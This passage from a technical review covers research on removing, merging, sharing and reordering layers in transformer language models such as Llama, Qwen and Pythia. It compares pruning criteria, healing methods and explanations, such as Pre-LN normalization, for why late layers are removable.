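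Removing five of the 32 layers from a version of Llama-2-7B with compressed weights also raised loss without lowering accuracy. Perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%.

BI and angular distance can both understate a layer's importance, because a small change in direction can change the model's answer. Suppose the stream is (10, 1, 0), and the unembedding matrix ignores the first number, takes A's logit from the second and B's from the third. A layer that changes the stream to (10, 1, 2) switches the answer from A to B. The cosine similarity between its input and output is 0.98, so its BI is only 0.02. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that, across a range of models, the correlation between cosine similarity and the damage done by removing a layer was often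 weak or moderate. They conclude that cosine similarity is a poor proxy for that damage, and recommend removing each layer and measuring the drop in accuracy, which takes more computation.

### Deleting the last layers and retraining the end

In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), Lu, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing which layers to delete, including BI, the increase in perplexity after deleting each layer, and a gradient-based estimate of each layer's effect on the loss. They found that the simplest method, deleting the last quarter of the layers, was the most reliable. Unlike Gromov and colleagues, they deleted the final layer too.

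They also compared methods of healing. LoRA works like QLoRA but doesn't compress the frozen weights. The alternative was to retrain the output head (the unembedding matrix) fully, either alone or together with the last few remaining layers. Both kinds of healing used Alpaca-cleaned, a dataset of instructions and responses with 12.7 million tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight of its 32 layers removed, where "average" covers MMLU and seven other multiple-choice benchmarks:

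| Layers deleted | What was retrained | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67.9% | 63.0% |
| Last eight | LoRA additions | 63.4% | 52.7% |
| Last eight | Output head | 61.2% | 56.0% |
| Last eight | Output head and last three remaining layers | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Lowest BI | LoRA additions | 24.2% | 40.8% |
| Smallest rise in perplexity | LoRA additions | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| Gradient-based score | LoRA additions | 28.6% | 48.0% |
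| Gradient-based score | Output head and last three remaining layers | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The run that retrained only the output head bears most directly on finalization. The first 24 layers kept their original weights, so the stream after layer 24 was the same as in the intact model for any prompt. A new linear map from that stream to the vocabulary was enough to score 61.2% on MMLU. Most of the information needed for the intact model's score was therefore already available after layer 24 in a form that a linear map could decode, though not necessarily the original output head. This resembles the tuned lens, except that the training target was the text of the responses rather than the model's own final distribution.

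The two gradient-based rows show that a collapse in accuracy does not necessarily mean the deleted layers held essential knowledge. MMLU accuracy was close to chance with LoRA, but retraining the end of the network brought it to 62.8%.

That retraining changed 1.18 billion parameters, compared with 15.7 million for LoRA, so it had more capacity to learn new material. Lu and colleagues checked for a general advantage by applying both methods to the intact model, where the average scores were almost equal (63.4% and 63.5%). Their results with different training data are also evidence against practice on the test format as the explanation. The pruned model scored 58.9% on MMLU after retraining on MMLU's own training questions, but 67.5% after retraining on Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset. The higher score was close to the intact model's.

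BI's failure in this comparison is hard to reconcile with ShortGPT's results. Men and colleagues kept Llama-2-7B's MMLU score nearly intact without healing, but Lu and colleagues got 23.9% after using BI and LoRA on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama-2-7B. Lu and colleagues calculated BI from ten passages of only 128 tokens each. Using up to 50 passages did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score much, so the number of passages is probably not the reason, though their length might be.

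Perplexity on ordinary text is also a poor guide to which layers matter for MMLU accuracy. In *PRUNE&COMP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed five of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B without healing. When they chose the layers whose removal raised perplexity least, average perplexity on three text collections was 15.5, but MMLU accuracy was 26.8%. When they chose a continuous block by cosine similarity, perplexity was worse, at 27.6, but MMLU accuracy was 62.4%.

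### The magnitude gap

Deleting a layer also leaves the residual stream too small. Chen and colleagues found that every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increases the size of the stream. The largest increase, in an early layer, exceeded 70%. Neither BI nor angular distance can detect these increases, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so a layer that doubled the stream without changing its direction would score as perfectly removable on both.

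The length of the residual stream matters because each sublayer normalizes its input, so what it adds doesn't shrink when the stream does. Suppose one layer lengthens the stream vector from 10 to 12, and the next layer adds a vector of length 3. That addition is 25% of the stream's length in the intact model, but 30% if the first layer is deleted. The deletion therefore gives later layers too much influence relative to everything before them.

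The correction is a single number for each deleted layer, estimated from sample texts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{\|X^{(\ell+1)}_{:,k}\|_1}{\|X^{(\ell)}_{:,k}\|_1}\right]$$

This divides each component's total absolute size after the layer by its total absolute size before the layer, then averages the ratios over the stream's $C$ components. Multiplying the stream by $\alpha$ at the gap restores its usual scale. Chen and colleagues instead build the factor into the weights, multiplying the embedding matrix and the output matrices of every earlier sublayer by $\alpha$, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Normalization cancels the factor at the input to each sublayer, so the earlier layers compute the same results as before, but at a larger scale.

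In the toy network, each of the three layers adds half of its input to the stream, so it scales the stream by 1.5 without changing its direction. Multiplying the stream by 1.5 would therefore fully make up for deleting any one layer. Real layers also change the stream's direction, which a single multiplier can't restore.

With seven layers removed from Llama-3-8B by BI, average perplexity rose from 8.5 to 58.4. Correcting the scale brought it down to 37.4. Removing the layers one at a time, and recalculating BI after each removal, brought it down to 38.4. The combination gave 27.2, still about three times the original. (Lu and colleagues found that one-at-a-time removal wasn't worth its cost, but they retrained the model after each step.)

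Accuracy improved less. On nine question-answering benchmarks, the pruned Llama-3-8B kept 87.6% of its original average with the combination, up from 83.8% without it. The gain was much larger for some choices of layers. With five layers chosen by a gradient-based score, the share rose from 65.9% to 90.6%. In Qwen3-8B the gains were mostly smaller, and in one of the ten comparisons the correction lowered the average. Part of the damage from deletion is therefore a mismatch of scale that can be repaired without training, and that part is not evidence about whether the deleted layers contributed to the answer.

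### Llama 3 and Qwen 3

Newer models tolerate less removal in some tests, but the difference depends heavily on how researchers choose the layers and whether they retrain the model. The closest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who removed seven of 32 layers from both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B without healing or scale correction. The table gives average perplexity, with the increase over the intact model in parentheses:

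| How the layers were chosen | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Smallest rise in perplexity | 23.6 (2.0×) | 18.2 (2.1×) |
| Lowest BI | 33.9 (2.9×) | 58.4 (6.8×) |
| Continuous block with the highest cosine similarity | 33.9 (2.9×) | 2,839 (332×) |
| Smallest weights | 89.6 (7.7×) | 40.8 (4.8×) |

Removing layers chosen by similarity-based methods damaged Llama-3-8B much more than the older model. Removing layers chosen by perplexity roughly doubled perplexity in both models, and removing layers chosen by the size of their weights did less damage to Llama-3-8B. The two models use different tokenizers, so even the relative increases in perplexity are only roughly comparable.

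Gromov and colleagues expected removing scattered layers to do more damage than removing a continuous block, because each gap creates a new mismatch, but Llama-3-8B did not show this pattern. Removing a continuous block of five layers raised perplexity about as much as removing the five layers with the lowest BI. At seven layers, removing a continuous block did far more damage, and the model kept only 60.3% of its average question-answering score, compared with 83.8% when the layers with the lowest BI were removed.

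Retraining the output head and last few layers narrows the difference between model generations. When Lu and colleagues removed the last eight layers and healed with LoRA, the average score fell by 5.8 points in Vicuna-7B and by 10.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they instead retrained the output head and the last three remaining layers, the scores fell by 4.3 and 4.9 points. They also removed progressively more layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, healing with LoRA, and judged the model damaged after removing about 16 of its 32 layers, which is close to the limit for Llama-2. But MMLU was among the benchmarks that declined fastest before that point, so the range over which accuracy stays flat may be shorter.

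Qwen3-8B kept 84.8% of its average question-answering score when seven of its 36 layers were removed by BI without healing, about the same as Llama-3-8B. The first Qwen models fell to chance on MMLU when a similar share of their layers was removed. But Chen and colleagues report MMLU results only for Llama-3-8B, so these figures can't show whether Qwen3-8B is more robust than the first Qwen models.

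There is less evidence for larger recent models. In the conference version of *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended their method to Llama-3-70B and report that it beat other pruning methods by 4.3% to 9.6%. These margins are between pruned models, so they do not show how much accuracy was lost relative to the intact model.

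## Merging, swapping and sharing layers

If a model keeps its accuracy after losing a layer, that layer may have done nothing useful, or another layer may do similar work and compensate for its loss. Deletion alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have tried interventions that keep part of what deletion removes. They merge several layers' weights into one layer, reuse one layer's weights in several places, or run all the layers in a different order.

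### Merging neighbors into one layer

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, start from a base layer with weights $\theta_l$ and fold the $m$ layers after it into it. For each later layer, they take the difference between its weights and the base layer's, and add all the differences to the base:

$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \sum_{k=1}^{m} (\theta_{l+k} - \theta_l)$$

They then discard the $m$ later layers. Suppose one weight is 0.10 in the base layer and 0.12 and 0.09 in the next two. The differences are 0.02 and −0.01, so the merged weight is 0.11. With only one later layer, the formula returns that layer's weights unchanged, which is the same as deleting the base layer. Merging therefore differs from deletion only when it combines three or more layers.

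LaCo works downward from the top of the model. After each trial merge, it runs a few sentences (ten from Wikipedia for the Llama-2 models) through the merged and original models and compares their last-layer outputs by cosine similarity. If the average similarity is above a set threshold, LaCo keeps the merge and skips down a few layers before trying the next one. Otherwise it undoes the merge and tries again one layer lower. Comparing outputs at the end of the network captures a merge's effect on all the later layers, which angular distance across a block cannot do, but this method still has the other weaknesses of cosine similarity.

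Without any retraining, the merged models scored as follows, where "average" covers 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Layers | Average | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 → 23 | 46.6 → 37.5 | 45.9 → 26.5 | 19.7 → 15.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 → 30 | 55.5 → 47.6 | 55.6 → 45.9 | 23.6 → 14.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 32 → 23 | 56.5 → 41.8 | 54.3 → 31.5 | 20.8 → 12.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 40 → 30 | 60.7 → 53.9 | 58.8 → 51.4 | 25.0 → 12.3 |

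Three of the four models kept more than 80% of their original performance, and Baichuan2-7B kept 73%. As with ShortGPT, these percentages include points from guessing, and Llama-2-7B's MMLU score is close to chance.

ShortGPT removed the same shares of parameters as LaCo from the same four models, with almost the opposite effect in Llama-2-7B. ShortGPT nearly preserved the MMLU score but ruined the XSum summaries, while LaCo lost nearly all of the model's ability on MMLU and kept most of its XSum score. The two methods also chose their layers differently, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of merging. It does show that a model can lose multiple-choice accuracy and still write summaries, or the reverse.

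The number of layers removed also predicts LaCo's results poorly. When Yang and colleagues used milder settings that left Llama-2-7B with 28 layers, its average score was 36.1, slightly lower than with 23 layers.

Retraining all the weights of the 23-layer model on about a billion tokens reduced its loss to around 1.6. This is similar to the 1.75 reported for the original Llama-2-7B, though the two losses were measured on different text. Its average on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent rose only from 25.9 to 27.4, far below the original model's 38.9. The healing experiments also restored the ability to predict ordinary text without restoring exam scores.

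Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning via Merging*, choose layers to merge by asking whether they arrange a set of inputs in the same pattern. Their method, MKA, first records a layer's vector $H_i$ for each input $i$ and gives every pair of inputs an affinity, which is higher the closer their vectors are:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|H_i - H_j\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly affinity falls with distance. Dividing each row of $W$ by its total gives the probabilities of a random walk from input to input. The main eigenvectors of this walk assign each input a few coordinates, known as a diffusion map. MKA estimates how much information two layers' maps share, accounting for each layer's entropy, and merges the most similar pairs of layers.

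A diffusion map depends only on the distances between inputs, so the encoding doesn't affect it. In the earlier example, layer 25 swaps the two numbers in the stream, which leaves every distance unchanged. MKA would therefore rate the stream's pattern as identical before and after the swap, although the model needs the swap to give its answer. A high score means that two layers hold much the same information about the inputs, but not that either layer can replace the other.

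Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B lost 2.82% on MMLU at a compression ratio of 43.75%, or 14 of its 32 layers. This is much better than LaCo's result for Llama-2-7B, and it suggests that merging well-chosen layers can preserve MMLU accuracy even at high compression.

### Reusing a neighbor's weights

*SHARP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's full depth but has some layers reuse an earlier layer's MLP weights. The method is meant to speed up models on phones, where loading weights from memory takes most of the time. Every layer still runs and keeps its own attention sublayer, which is the useful feature for a theory of what layers do.

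Their first test replaced one MLP at a time in Llama-2-7B with the MLP from the layer before, then measured perplexity on mathematical text, dialogues and two sets of instructions. Most replacements did not raise perplexity much, except those involving the first and last layers. This could mean that neighboring MLPs do similar work. But replacing an MLP may also do little harm because the model barely depends on it, as with most of the single layers that Belrose and colleagues deleted. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each replacement with deleting the same MLP.

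SHARP then adds a small trainable correction. If $\Theta_j$ is a weight matrix in the reference layer, the version for a later layer $l$ is:

$$\Theta'_l = \alpha \Theta_j + A_l B_l$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number, and $A_l$ and $B_l$ are thin matrices like those used in LoRA. A full MLP matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 by 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. With a rank of 400, the two thin matrices together have about 6 million, or 13% as many. Replacing 14 of the 32 MLPs this way cuts the stored MLP parameters by about 38%, and replacing 24 cuts them by about 65%.

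Training has two stages. The first trains each replaced MLP's correction separately to reproduce the original MLP's output on the same inputs. The second trains all the corrections together on the model's ordinary prediction task. With no more than 50,000 training examples, Wang and colleagues recovered the model's perplexity on the kinds of text used for training, and they report effective recovery even with three quarters of the MLPs replaced. The first stage mattered most when one layer replaced several. But the corrections have millions of parameters of their own, so successful recovery doesn't measure how similar the original layers were.

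In LaCo, Yang and colleagues argue that neighboring layers have similar weights because their corresponding matrices generally differ by no more than 200 in L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences. Over 45 million entries, that is a typical difference of about 0.03 per entry, which is small only if the weights are much larger. Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the size of the weights and concluded instead that adjacent layers' parameters differ a lot, even though their outputs are alike.

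Two MLPs could compute the same function with very different weights, because the order of an MLP's internal neurons is arbitrary. Merging weights entry by entry may therefore combine unrelated neurons. SHARP's first training stage avoids this by matching outputs instead.

The later MLPs were easier to replace. Wang and colleagues found layers 5 to 15 crucial for performance. Keeping 12 original MLPs and concentrating the replacements in the later part of the model worked better than concentrating them in the earlier part. It also worked better than spreading the replacements evenly and keeping 14 original MLPs. So for perplexity on familiar kinds of text, much of what the late MLPs contribute can be rebuilt from other layers and a modest number of new parameters. This does not mean the late layers are idle, because the model still needs that contribution.

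### Changing the order

Swapping two layers keeps all of their weights and changes only the input each one receives. If $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the updates of two neighboring layers, the original pair produces $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$, and the swapped pair produces $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$. The difference between these outputs is:

$$\bigl[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\bigr] - \bigl[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\bigr]$$

Each bracket measures how much one layer's update changes when the other layer runs first. If neither layer responds much to the other's update, both brackets are small and the swap does little. Deleting the first layer also removes $f(x)$ itself:

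$$f(x) + \bigl[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\bigr]$$

In the toy network where each of three layers adds half of its input, swapping any two layers leaves the output at exactly 3.375, but deleting any one lowers it. Every layer is therefore necessary for the output, even though their order makes no difference. Order matters only when layers affect each other unequally. For example, if one layer adds 1 to the stream and the other doubles it, a stream that starts at 1 ends at 4 in that order and at 3 in the reverse order.

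In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped adjacent layers, running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$, and for comparison deleted only layer $\ell$. They tested each change separately at every depth in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each altered model on a million tokens of varied text and recorded how often its top token matched the original model's. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions, which is zero only when the distributions are identical.

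The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-token accuracy without fine-tuning. This range evidently excludes interventions on the first layer, which made every model's output probabilities nearly uninformative. The plots behind the range show how often the top token stayed the same, so a single deletion or swap could change a substantial minority of predictions. Scores on three benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, also fell least when the altered layer was in the middle.

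Swapping the last two layers caused a similar collapse in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Belrose and colleagues point out that the first layer was also exceptionally important in earlier experiments on residual image networks.

Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Deleting idle layers would have done no harm, so these layers were contributing something, and much of that contribution survived the swap. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, though they call for further experiments.

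A model's tolerance of a swap doesn't show whether the two layers do the same work, so Lad and colleagues compared the vectors that sublayers wrote to the residual stream before and after a swap in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In roughly the first half of both models, when an MLP was moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the MLP it displaced than to its own usual output. This suggests that neighboring MLPs in that half do overlapping work and that what each one adds depends partly on its position.

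In the second half of the layers, a moved MLP still produced much the same vector, which was nearly at right angles to its neighbors' outputs. These MLPs seem more specialized. In the later layers of GPT-2 XL, the attention outputs were similar to one another, while in Pythia-1.4B they became dissimilar and more sensitive to position. A late layer can therefore be swapped without much harm even with a neighbor that does different work, because both layers still contribute. Deleting the layer would remove its contribution, and the swap result does not guarantee that another layer would replace it.

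*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) extends reordering to many middle layers together in Llama-2-7B and BERT, an older model that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Performance declined gradually when the middle layers ran in reverse or random order, and random order did better. One proposed explanation is that reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas a random arrangement leaves half of the pairs in the right order on average.

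In the experiment with parallel layers, each middle layer receives the same early vector, so none can use another's result. The model then passes the average of their outputs to the remaining layers. In the toy network, running all three layers in parallel on an input of 1 gives three outputs of 1.5, which average to 1.5. That is far from the normal 3.375, but closer to it than the 1 that results from skipping all three.

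On Llama-2-7B, running middle layers in parallel also worked better than skipping them, but worse than running them in reverse order. As the number of parallel layers grew, performance fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model needed to run at least some of these layers in sequence to solve the math problems, while the other benchmarks apparently depend less on one middle layer building on another's output.

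### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers tolerate disruption because a model's computation passes through four stages, each spread over several layers. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The boundaries are approximate, the stages can overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may follow different paths. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the NeurIPS conference, describes the overall contribution as a hypothesis, where the preprint called it a framework. Its abstract gives the same 72% to 95% range as the preprint.

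The first stage, detokenization, joins the pieces of words and names into larger units. Attention measurements support this account, since heads in early layers concentrate on nearby tokens and do so less as depth increases. In Pythia-2.8B, one early attention head moves information from the first pieces of a long word to its last piece. The model's failure after its first layer is deleted is consistent with detokenization but isn't specific evidence for it, because the deletion would disrupt every later computation whatever the first layer did. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding matrix.

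In the second stage, feature engineering, the model is supposed to build meanings it does not yet use to predict a token. To look for such meanings, Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's vectors to decide whether a word, such as "bank", had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. Even the best classifiers were right less than 65% of the time on this two-way choice, so the signal was weak.

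The claim that the model isn't yet using this information for prediction is more conjectural. It is based on the logit lens, which showed widely spread probabilities in the early and middle layers but can miss a prediction stored in another encoding.

Prediction ensembling, the third stage, begins around the middle of the model. From there on, the logit lens shows probability concentrating on fewer tokens and moving closer to the final distribution. Lad and colleagues also multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens' logits it directly raises or lowers. They define prediction neurons as those that strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens and have little effect on most others. These neurons start to appear near the midpoint and become more common in later layers, which supports the claim that later MLPs promote particular tokens. The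 proposed explanation for the models' robustness is that many neurons act as an ensemble and can compensate for one another, but the neuron counts don't test this.

The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the model is thought to remove leftover features and narrow the distribution over next tokens. Near the output, suppression neurons, which make a small set of tokens much less likely, become more common and eventually outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP output vectors are also longest in the final layers. These measurements show that late MLPs can make large changes to the logits and that many neurons make particular tokens less likely. The claim that these tokens are obsolete guesses left by earlier layers is an interpretation.

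An experiment by Lad and colleagues supports the sharpening account more directly. They took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. When the block came from the second half of the model, the final distribution had lower entropy than in the original model, meaning its probability was concentrated on fewer tokens. The experiment repeated whole layers, so it doesn't show that the suppression neurons caused the change. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark accuracy, so the extra passes changed some answers as well as narrowing the distribution.

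## Why deep layers can be removed at all

A model might keep its accuracy after pruning even if it had not settled on an answer before the deleted layers. Training may have left the late layers too weak to matter, or the benchmark may not need what they contribute.

### How normalization can weaken deep layers

Most recent language models normalize only the input to each sublayer, a design called Pre-LN. The original transformer instead used Post-LN, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition. Pre-LN makes training more stable, but the stream can keep growing as layers add to it.

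A calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows why this growth could weaken late layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. After $L$ layers, the stream's expected squared length is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The fifth layer then adds a vector about half as long as the stream it receives, and the 101st adds one about a tenth as long as the stream it receives. Real layers can partly compensate by learning to produce larger outputs.

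Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, develop this idea into an explanation of why late layers are removable. They follow the variance $\sigma^2_\ell$ of the numbers in the stream at layer $\ell$, which is proportional to the stream's squared length when those numbers average zero. A sublayer's input is normalized, so its output has roughly the same variance at any depth. Adding that output to the stream, and allowing for some correlation between the two, gives the following recursion, leaving out constants:

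$$\sigma^2_{\ell+1} \approx \sigma^2_\ell\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

Starting from 1, the variance goes to 2, 3.4, 5.3 and 7.6. The next step is to ask how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input:

$$\frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{LN}(x_\ell)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{LN}(x_\ell)}{\partial x_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the stream passing by unchanged. The other term comes from the sublayer, and its last factor scales as $1/\sigma_\ell$ because normalization divides by the standard deviation. As the stream grows, the sublayer's term shrinks and the layer's derivative approaches $I$, which is the derivative of a layer that only copies its input. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for Llama-2-7B and found that they moved closer to $I$ with depth.

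The derivation assumes independent, normally distributed weights and activations and nearly uniform attention, none of which holds exactly in a trained model. It also shows only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The claim that very deep layers become identity maps relies on a theorem that uses the exponential case, but iterating the recursion above gives growth closer to the square of depth.

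A layer can also have a derivative near the identity and still change its input, just as the function $x + 5$ has a derivative of exactly 1 but changes every input. A late layer could add nearly the same vector to every stream and still alter the logits. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a late layer's contribution depends weakly on its input than that the contribution is small.

The experimental evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of normalization by deleting single layers, without healing, from Pre-LN models (Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek) and a Post-LN model (BERT-Large). In the Pre-LN models, most layers after about the 18th could be deleted individually with little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, tested on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, deleting late layers did the most damage and deleting early ones did little.

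BERT differs from the other models in many ways besides normalization, so the researchers also trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. This repeated a comparison from *Mix-LN* (2024), which proposed combining Post-LN and Pre-LN. Again, the early layers could be removed under Post-LN, and most layers after the first could be removed under Pre-LN. However, models this small score poorly on most benchmarks, so removing even an important layer could lower their accuracy only slightly on those tests.

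### A proposed remedy and later tests

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input to each sublayer by one over the square root of the layer's depth:

$$\text{LN}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$$

The sublayers in layer 16 thus receive inputs a quarter of the usual size. This slows the growth of the residual stream, but it also shrinks what each late layer adds. Whether late layers gain influence depends on which effect is larger, and that has to be tested experimentally.

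In that 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the final layer reached about 175 during ordinary Pre-LN training and stayed near 25 with scaling. Perplexity fell at every size in the main comparison:

| Model size | Training tokens | Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
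| 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, or perplexity from 14.7 to 12.2. In the 130M model, scaling also made the damage from deleting single layers more even, and deleting late layers reduced accuracy more than it did without scaling. These results fit the explanation, but the training runs were short. Llama-2 was trained on about 100 times as many tokens as this 7B model.

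Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the scaling remedy in longer runs and found little benefit. They trained a 360M model on 200 billion tokens and a 1.7B model on 400 billion. Scaling lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.18 to 2.16 but left the larger one's almost unchanged, at 1.97 compared with 1.96. With scaling, the 1.7B model's score rose from 34.8% to 44.4% on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks but fell from 13.8% to 11.0% on math word problems.

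Scaling also did not make the late layers more important. Using the tuned lens, Kapl and colleagues found that the scaled models reached their best accuracy on a reasoning task at an earlier layer than the ordinary models. The scaled models also had a lower depth score, a measure from Csordás and colleagues of how far into the network the computation continues.

Late layers can matter more when a model is trained differently. Kapl and colleagues started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training, until it had the same 24 layers as the ordinary 1.7B model. On the reasoning task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also reduced the grown models' performance more. All of these models used Pre-LN, so Pre-LN alone does not make late layers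 dispensable, and the training method matters too. The models also had almost the same loss, which shows that models can predict text about equally well but differ greatly in how much they depend on their late layers.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, found more support for the diagnosis. They trained Pre-LN models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and kept the other settings fixed. To score each layer, they replaced it with the linear map that best imitated it, and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model. (Their table of results instead counts all 12 layers of the shallow model as effective, which doesn't match the 0.75.)

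Adding layers still lowered perplexity slightly, from 13.72 to 13.47 as the models grew from 0.9 to 2.3 billion parameters. The score would also count any layer whose work is linear as useless, even one the model needs, such as the layer in the earlier example that swaps two numbers.

Muhtar and colleagues link better use of depth to several forms of sparsity. These include stronger weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only some of the MLP parameters for each token. Combining such measures in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters raised downstream accuracy by 4.6 points.

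LayerNorm Scaling has found some use, for example in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models. But in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned at each depth, while ordinary Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers. So although late layers in ordinary Pre-LN models do tend to change the stream relatively little, slowing the stream's growth does not reliably make them more useful.

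### Different tests pick different layers

Methods such as ShortGPT give each layer one score and treat redundancy as a property of the model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, asked whether the removable layers stay the same when the goal of pruning changes. They pruned Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with two goals. One was to keep perplexity low on C4 web text. The other was to preserve the margin by which a model favors correct answers on a set of commonsense questions. For each goal they ran seven search algorithms, removed either seven or nine layers, and did no healing. (They call the combination of goal and sample text a "calibration configuration", which has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence.)

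Pruning for perplexity mostly removed neighboring layers from the middle and later parts of the model. Pruning for the question margin spread the removals more widely. The following results are for seven layers removed one at a time, with each step choosing the layer whose loss did the least harm to the goal. Perplexity is the average over three text collections, and accuracy the average over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

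| Model | Goal of pruning | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None removed | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low perplexity | 19.8 | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question margin | 656.7 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Low perplexity | 23.1 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question margin | 994.0 | 61.0% |

The two pruned versions of Qwen3-8B had almost the same average accuracy, but one had 43 times the perplexity of the other. The high-perplexity version scored 86.4% on BoolQ, close to the intact model's 86.6%, while the other scored 69.5%. The layers removed from the high-perplexity version therefore mattered little for BoolQ but were essential for predicting ordinary text.

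BoolQ alone is weak evidence. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report its scores separately from their other benchmarks because pruning can shift a model's preference for "yes" or "no" and move the score by 20 points or more.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the goal matters more than the search algorithm. This holds for perplexity, which changed by factors of ten to a thousand when the goal changed. But the two had similar effects on average accuracy, which moved by at most 5.8 points when the goal changed and 7.5 when the algorithm did.

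The algorithms did not always agree on the layers either. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of layers two sets share by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of seven with five layers in common score 5/9, or 0.56. When the goal was low perplexity, average agreement was 0.63 for the Llama models but only 0.36 for Qwen3-8B, where no layer was chosen by all seven algorithms.

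Each goal came with its own sample text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the text. Each setting was also run with only one random seed. The abstract of the ICML conference version, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, is more cautious than the preprint and states that the goal "may play a larger role" than the search algorithm.

### Neighboring layers and repair

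To avoid the uncertainty of search algorithms, Su and colleagues grouped the layers of four models into pairs and tested the deletion of every combination of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 16 pairs, so there are 8,008 ways to delete six of them. In total, they measured the perplexity of about 53,000 pruned models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

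A few pairs, usually the earliest, more than doubled perplexity when deleted alone. Among the rest, deleting two nearby pairs raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess faded over a distance of roughly three to six layers. We would expect this pattern if neighboring layers can compensate for each other's removal, like the two layers in the earlier example that could be removed separately but not together.

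The extra drop in performance remained when Su and colleagues replaced each deleted layer with its average output, so a missing constant can't explain it. The nearby layers' contributions varied with the input, and the model needed at least some of them.

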